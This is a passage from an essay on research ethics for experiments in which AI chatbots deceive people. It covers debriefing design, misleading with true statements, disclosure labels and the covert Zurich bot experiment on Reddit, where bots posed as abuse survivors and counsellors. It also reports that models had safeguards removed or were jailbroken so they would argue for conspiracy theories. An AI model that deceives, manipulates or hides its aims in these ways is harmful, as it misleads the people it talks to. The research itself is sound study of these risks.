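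Costello and colleagues had an automated fact-checker assess the theories that participants chose. It rated 91% false, 2% true and 7% in between. About 2,000 people talked to a chatbot that argued for their theory, so roughly 180 may have had a theory that the evidence didn't clearly refute. For these people, a large fall in belief after the debriefing is a warning sign.

Overshoot can also hide a residual effect, as it may have done in those experiments. To find out, researchers could add a fourth group that reads the fact-check without using the deceptive chatbot. If that group's belief falls by 10 points and the misled groups end only 6 points below where they started, 4 points of the deception's effect probably remain.

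Researchers should also include a true statement on the same subject, such as a known, minor side effect of the vaccine, to check whether the debriefing made people doubt true information. *Debriefings in Misinformation Research Should Include Fact-Checks to Reduce False Beliefs* reports this kind of doubt about true news after a standard debriefing.

### Misleading with true statements

Paltering, or misleading people with true statements, is hard to correct because there is no false sentence to retract. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate information, about 6% of its claims for the conspiracy theories were false. Each conversation had about 12 checkable claims, so participants saw less than one false claim on average. A debriefing that listed only falsehoods would have given many of them a blank list. Yet even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate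 claims, belief in the conspiracy theories rose by about 11 points in each of the first two experiments and by 5 points in the third.

A chatbot arguing for chemtrails could say, truthfully, that governments have paid for aircraft to release silver iodide into clouds. The participant draws the false conclusion herself. Telling her that the statement is accurate won't help, and telling her that it is false would be a lie. The debriefing has to correct the conclusion:

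- The chatbot wanted you to conclude that the trails behind airliners are chemicals.
- It used a true fact about cloud seeding, which is meant to make particular clouds produce rain or snow.
- It left out that the trails behind airliners are mostly ice, which forms when water vapour in the exhaust freezes.
- Putting a true fact next to an unrelated claim, so that the two seem connected, is a common way to mislead.

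The last line follows advice from Greene and colleagues, who recommend explaining the misleading strategy, such as cherry-picking, as well as the facts. The omitted fact probably does more to correct the participant's belief, since it gives her another explanation for what she sees in the sky. No experiment has compared a debriefing of this kind with a list of false claims. Such a test would be worthwhile because newer models may make fewer false claims but still produce arguments for misleading conclusions.

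If a text misled people using only true statements (paltering), the comprehension check should ask what the evidence as a whole supports, because a question such as "Which of these statements was false?" has no answer.

### Checking the chatbot that corrects

Belief ratings won't reveal a correcting chatbot's own mistakes, because an invented fact *against* chemtrails also pushes the slider in the right direction.

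Costello and colleagues report accuracy figures for the persuading chatbots but not for the debriefing one. According to their methods section, standard GPT-4o held the corrective conversations in all four experiments, including the one in which a jailbroken model had done the persuading. When standard GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories in the second and third experiments, 4% to 5% of its claims were false. If it was about as accurate when debriefing and made as many claims, it introduced roughly one new falsehood for every two participants. Its debriefing instructions asked for verifiable facts, which may have helped, but its instructions in the third experiment also asked for verifiable facts, and 4% of its claims there were still false.

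The simplest remedy is to run the debriefing transcripts through the same automated fact-check as the persuasion transcripts, then write to anyone who received a false correction. Automated checkers also make errors, so people should check a random sample of claims. If they check 300 and find none false, the true error rate is very probably below 1%. At 12 claims per conversation, even a 1% error rate would expose about one participant in eight to a false claim from the debriefer. A board might accept that if the errors are minor and the researchers follow them up.

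### What published guidance asks for

Greene and colleagues' ten recommendations are the fullest published guidance on debriefing in misinformation research. Several closely match this design: researchers should list every falsehood a participant saw, explain why each one is false, and make sure everyone exposed can read the debriefing.

They ask for less on verification. They recommend testing whether participants understood how they were misled, for example with a multiple-choice question. None of the ten includes a belief rating after the debriefing, an unexposed control group, a follow-up or a margin for an acceptable residual effect, although the article says that a debriefing can be used to assess its own effectiveness. Murphy and Greene (2023), in *Conducting ethical misinformation research*, call effective debriefing an essential requirement, which is hard to meet without measuring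 the effect. They also recommend an open dialogue with participants to learn their views. That dialogue would be a good place to discuss how large a residual effect people would accept.

In other respects, the guidance goes further than a verification design. Greene and colleagues tell researchers to ask first whether they need real-world misinformation and whether a less harmful topic would do. They also want the debriefing to separate facts from politics. Researchers can tell participants that scientists agree on the need to cut carbon emissions, but should not tell them which policy to use. A chatbot debriefer would need that limit in its instructions, because an argument about a policy can easily look like a correction.

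The design conflicts with the advice not to show people misinformation they haven't encountered, because the group that reads only the fact-check would first see the migraine claim there. Researchers can avoid most of the confusion by presenting the text to this group as an ordinary fact-check.

Most research teams can't recruit 1,000 people per group just to test a debriefing, and it would be wasteful for every team to try. One large study could test a debriefing for a given kind of claim, and later studies could reuse it with only a third rating, a follow-up and further corrections where people need them. For chatbots, the large study would have to test the model, its instructions and the fact-check on its output together. A team that switched to a more persuasive model would have to repeat the test, since a debriefing that removes a 12-point shift may not remove a 23-point one.

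## Which deceptive AI behaviours can be tested on people

Researchers rule out some experiments before they plan a debriefing. Several AI persuasion papers explain what the researchers avoided and why. Because of these choices, some kinds of deception have only been measured in a mild form.

### What researchers have ruled out

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* measured small harms because its researchers at Google DeepMind regard causing real harm as indefensible. The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative AI practices only when they cause "significant harm" or are likely to, so the experiment tested milder harms than the law covers. Participants could at most sign a petition, ask to speak to an adviser, or give up part of a bonus worth a few dollars. The researchers argue that small harms to many people can add up to a large harm to society. That is a good reason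 to study political persuasion, but a weaker one for studying medical advice, where the worry is that one person stops taking a drug she needs.

They also told the chatbot in one group not to invent misinformation, and they seem to have lost little by doing so. In the conversations about public policy, 8.8% of that chatbot's messages contained a manipulative tactic, such as an appeal to fear or guilt, compared with 30.3% for a chatbot told to use such tactics. Yet the two chatbots did not differ significantly in how much they changed people's views. Costello and colleagues got a different result with conspiracy theories, where an instruction to be accurate cut the chatbot's effect by about two thirds. Most policy questions have true arguments on both sides, but few true arguments support a conspiracy theory such as chemtrails. Researchers can therefore study political persuasion without having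 the chatbot lie, unless they want to measure how well lies work.

Costello and colleagues set two limits, but only the use of mock social media posts was for ethical reasons. The other limit was to admit only people who were unsure of their theory. Believers and sceptics differ in many ways, so including them would have made it hard to compare arguing for a theory with arguing against it. They call sowing doubt in sceptics and entrenching believers "important practical next steps". The screening still protected people, since a convinced believer might have left with firmer views and a sceptic had more to lose.

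The results are harder to interpret because the posts were mock ones. The share of people who would publicly share a post supporting the theory rose by almost nine percentage points after they talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or Grok 4, but neither rise was statistically significant. When the chatbots argued against the theories, that share fell by 24 points. Costello and colleagues cite evidence that what people say they would share is a fair guide to what they do share. But participants had no audience, so the study can't show whether friends' reactions would have strengthened a new belief.

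A model's safeguards can also limit an experiment. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it tried in only 21% of conversations, and average belief in the theories fell by 14 points. To test deception with such a model, researchers would first have to remove its safeguards, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

### The behaviours that are hardest to test

False medical advice is hard to test because the correction may come too late. Someone who reads that she no longer needs her blood-pressure tablets might skip one that evening, and a debriefing the next day can correct her belief but can't undo the missed dose. Nor can it undo a bad investment that someone has already made.

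DeepMind avoided both problems by inventing the supplements and the investment funds, but this also removed much of what makes bad advice dangerous, such as a patient's fears or the chance of losing savings. The chatbots had the least effect on health decisions, and one was less likely than the information cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. The researchers suggest that the model's safeguards on health made it repetitive, and that the cards, which showed invented reviews from other users, may have been unusually convincing. Neither explanation implies that people generally resist bad health advice from AI.

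Deception that lasts weeks is even harder to test. A chatbot might spend a month gaining a person's trust before misleading them. To reproduce this, researchers would have to send participants home deceived every day. Participants could act on the false belief, pass it on to their families, or drop out before the debriefing. They might also have grown fond of the chatbot, and a list of its false claims would do little to console them.

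Children can't consent for themselves, and a parent who agreed on their behalf would have to know about the deception and keep it secret. The DeepMind researchers leave mental health, companionship and romance to future work, along with personalised techniques that exploit vulnerable people. *The Hidden Puppet Master* came a little closer to testing people in distress. Participants chose which questions to ask, and one option was "I feel lonely and like I have no one to talk to". In those conversations, the chatbot's harmful aim was to make people depend on it. But the study does not report how many of the participants who chose this option were lonely.

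Excluding vulnerable people may hide the largest effects. Costello and colleagues estimated how much people's belief in a theory would differ depending on whether a chatbot argued for or against it. The difference was about 18 points for the quarter of participants who were hardest to persuade and 39 for the quarter who were easiest. People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction. It would be useful to know whether lonely or frightened people are also easier to persuade, but finding out would mean deceiving them.

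To measure how long a false belief lasts, researchers have to leave it uncorrected. They can instead follow up with people whom a chatbot persuaded of something true, or of a political opinion, as Hackenburg and colleagues did after a month. But a false belief may last for a different length of time, since people may come across the truth elsewhere. Greene and Murphy suggest debriefing some participants later, which would measure this directly but leave those participants misled for longer.

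Hiding that a persuader is an AI system is easier to test, at least in a weak form. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Jones and colleagues told participants beforehand that their partner was an AI system. But people who have signed a consent form know they are in a study and may be on their guard. Testing covert AI on people with no reason to suspect anything requires people who haven't agreed to take part.

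### How a warning changes the result

People targeted by a real influence campaign aren't given a consent form, so an experiment that warns participants may underestimate how persuasive a chatbot is. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) measured the effect of a warning in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*. In late July 2026, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 government policies. They all used the same chatbot, which ran on a GPT-5.6 model, but were randomly assigned to receive different information about it beforehand.

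| What participants saw | People | Average shift towards the chatbot's position (0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 509 | 12.6 |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 494 | 13.1 |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 497 | 6.3 |

The label had almost no effect, and an equivalence test ruled out any difference larger than 3.7 points. This was probably because at least 98% of people in every group realised that they were talking to an AI chatbot. Almost 30% of the people who saw no label mistakenly remembered seeing one.

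The fuller disclosure, a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, cut the shift in half. The quoted instructions included the position the chatbot would argue for, its method, and an order to conceal its goal. The estimated reduction was 6.8 points compared with the label alone, with a plausible range of 4.4 to 9.3. The estimates showed a reduction for all 60 policies.

Consent forms rarely go into this much detail. The form used by Costello and colleagues said only that information in the study might be inaccurate, which probably weakens persuasion less than a card that reveals the whole plan. No experiment has compared the two, so nobody knows how much larger the effects in that study would have been without the warning. In *Just the Facts*, advance notice didn't stop debunking chatbots from working. In the newer experiment, learning that the chatbot was instructed to hide its goal may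 have put people off. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr can't tell whether it did, because they always disclosed the aim, the method and the concealment together.

People still moved by 6.3 points after the full disclosure. Researchers can therefore tell participants everything and still measure a chatbot's influence, as long as they treat the result as a low estimate of its effect on people who have not been told.

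### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Researchers with links to the University of Zurich tested AI-written comments on Reddit users without warning them. *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (Willison, 2025) reports that the experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. It took place on r/changemyview, a forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Users whose minds change award a "delta" to the comment that persuaded them. AI bots posted 1,783 comments there over four months, The Decoder reports.

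The forum's moderators described who the accounts had claimed to be in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025). One wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape. Others posed as a counsellor for abuse victims, a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital. A separate model used the posting history of the person each bot was answering to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, so that the bot could tailor its argument. The prompt for this task, which appears in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, included the false statement that the users had "provided informed consent".

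In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done, calling this a disclosure step in a study the university's ethics board had approved. The moderators complained to the university, and on 26 April they told the forum's members about the study and listed 13 accounts that were still active, so that people could read the comments in context. Reddit had already removed other accounts, so people who had argued with those had less information.

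The moderators, who had never agreed to the experiment, debriefed the participants. Their post disclosed the deception but couldn't correct its effects, because they didn't know whose minds had changed or which invented stories had changed them. Someone who had awarded a delta to a made-up abuse survivor might have kept the new opinion, and nobody followed this up.

According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, a researcher at the university presented the plan to its ethics committee in April 2024 as one of four studies. The committee called the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, so full compliance was impossible without the moderators' agreement. The committee's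 recommendations were not binding, and the researchers later switched from the planned arguments based on people's values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

It is unclear who was responsible. The university says that the lead researcher left in September 2024, before the experiment began, and that the researchers are responsible. But the committee told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It also promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. It declined to block publication, arguing that the project gave important insights and that the risks were minimal. The researchers later apologised and decided not to publish.

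The researchers defended the study by saying that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules and that disclosing the use of AI would have made the study unfeasible. They pointed out that people come to the forum for arguments against their own views, and said they had checked every comment for harm before posting it. According to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments*, they also said their work could help online communities protect people from more malicious uses of AI.

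Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results partly support the point about disclosure, because telling people about a chatbot's aim weakens its effect. But labelling the chatbot as AI made almost no difference in their experiment, so a label might have harmed the Zurich team's study less than they feared. The comparison is shaky because forum users, unlike survey participants, expect to be talking to people rather than a chatbot. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also say that their results don't apply to AI content in feeds.

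The critics objected to more than the lack of consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University said it had harmed the forum, because members could no longer trust that they were debating people. Ethics boards can easily overlook harm to a community.

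The study's scientific value is also doubtful. According to Vice's *AI Chatbots Secretly Ran a Mind-Control Experiment on Reddit*, a draft of the study claimed that the AI comments were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* objects that the researchers did not control for other bots, trolls, deleted posts or the forum's reward system. A delta also shows only that someone publicly conceded a point, perhaps briefly. The researchers justified their deception by the importance of the results, so these flaws also weaken their ethical defence.

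None of this rules out experiments on real forums. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias call the Zurich study unethical but defend experiments conducted openly. The moderators say they gladly help researchers who ask first, although they would have refused this study. Another community might agree to host unlabelled bots for a month if its members knew in general that this could happen. They would be warier than the users in Zurich's experiment, but the researchers would have their consent.

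### Substitutes for human participants

If researchers can't test a behaviour on people directly, they can replace the dangerous claim, the person or the whole experiment.

Using invented claims protects participants well, but the results may not carry over to real claims. In the DeepMind study, the chatbots were most effective on finance and least effective on health, and the results differed between India and the two Western countries. If results in one real domain predict results in another so poorly, we can't learn much about people's pension decisions from an effect on their choice between two imaginary funds.

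Another option is to have a language model play the participant. The DeepMind researchers generated such conversations to get more data and found more manipulative tactics in them than in conversations with real people, probably because simulated participants behave differently. Simulations can be a cheap way to find out what a chatbot might say, but they exaggerate how often it would say it, and they can't measure effects on people's beliefs.

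Automated checks of a chatbot's text have a similar weakness. *The Hidden Puppet Master* compared nine automated scores, several of them designed to detect manipulation, with how far 1,035 people had changed their minds. Eight had no detectable relationship with the size of the change. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14. The DeepMind results help explain this. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief, while maligning other people and making participants doubt their surroundings were associated with more. A checker that counts manipulative phrases would add these tactics together despite their opposite associations with belief change.

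The researchers then asked four language models to predict the change directly. Each model read the whole conversation, the statement and the person's first rating, then estimated the second rating.

| Model | Correlation with the actual change | Typical error (points) | Average bias (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 20.0 | −1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.44 | 21.9 | +2.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 21.3 | +2.1 |
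| DeepSeek V3.1 | 0.38 | 21.3 | −0.1 |

These correlations are much better than those of the automated scores, but the errors are large. People's actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22 points, and GPT-4o's errors were only slightly smaller than if it had predicted the average change for everybody. Information about participants' personalities and backgrounds didn't consistently help. The small average biases suggest that a model could estimate the effect on a group, even though it is unreliable about any one person.

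The models were also given conversations that real people had already had, so this method can't yet replace human participants. A test without people would need a simulated user, which would add its own errors. All four models did worst when a personalised chatbot was secretly steering people towards something good for them, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.34. The researchers suggest that subtler steering is harder to predict. If so, predictions would be least reliable for the hidden influence that is hardest to test on people. None of the four is a current model, and newer ones may do better.

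Records of deployed systems are the only substitute for experiments that lets researchers study real harm. Researchers can read conversations in which a chatbot gave a distressed person false advice, without having exposed anyone to that advice. But they usually don't know what the person believed beforehand or would have believed without the advice. Records of people arguing with each other can be useful too. The moderators of r/changemyview contrasted the Zurich study with OpenAI's research on persuasion, which used a downloaded copy of the forum and no unwitting participants.

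Using records can still upset people. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a study of Reddit posts that the researchers retracted after complaints, apologising for the distress they had caused. Consent is also a problem for private chats with an AI system, which people may consider more personal than public posts. A researcher who finds that a chatbot has misled someone about her medication has a good reason to tell her, but doing so may mean identifying her from records that were supposed to be anonymous.

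### How far a tested correction can extend the limits

It is reasonable to worry that the limits leave the most dangerous behaviours unmeasured, because developers use experiments on people in their safety assessments. DeepMind's results, for instance, contributed to the published documentation for its Gemini 3 Pro model. A reader of such a document might take a weak effect on imaginary supplements as evidence that the model is safe with real patients, which the experiment couldn't show.

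Researchers could arguably test more deceptive behaviours if they could prove that their corrections work. Costello and colleagues came close to this for conspiracy theories, at least within a single session. If corrections are just as reliable for false claims about a real vaccine, the case for banning such claims from experiments with consenting adults becomes much weaker. Researchers could also defend a delayed debriefing more easily if they knew that the correction would still work after a week, at least for a claim that nobody is likely to act on in the meantime.

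I find the second argument convincing for false beliefs about checkable facts, but not for much else. A correction can't undo what someone did while misled, and it may not relieve their distress. It also wouldn't have helped the Zurich researchers much, because it can't give people back the chance to refuse.

Researchers also have to persuade someone of a dangerous claim before they can show that a correction works for it. They could start with a mild version of the claim and a small group, and go further only if the correction leaves no meaningful residual effect, much as drug trials raise doses gradually. This could work for a rumour about a vaccine's side effects. It would be much harder to justify for advice to stop taking antidepressants, because even the first small group could come to serious harm.
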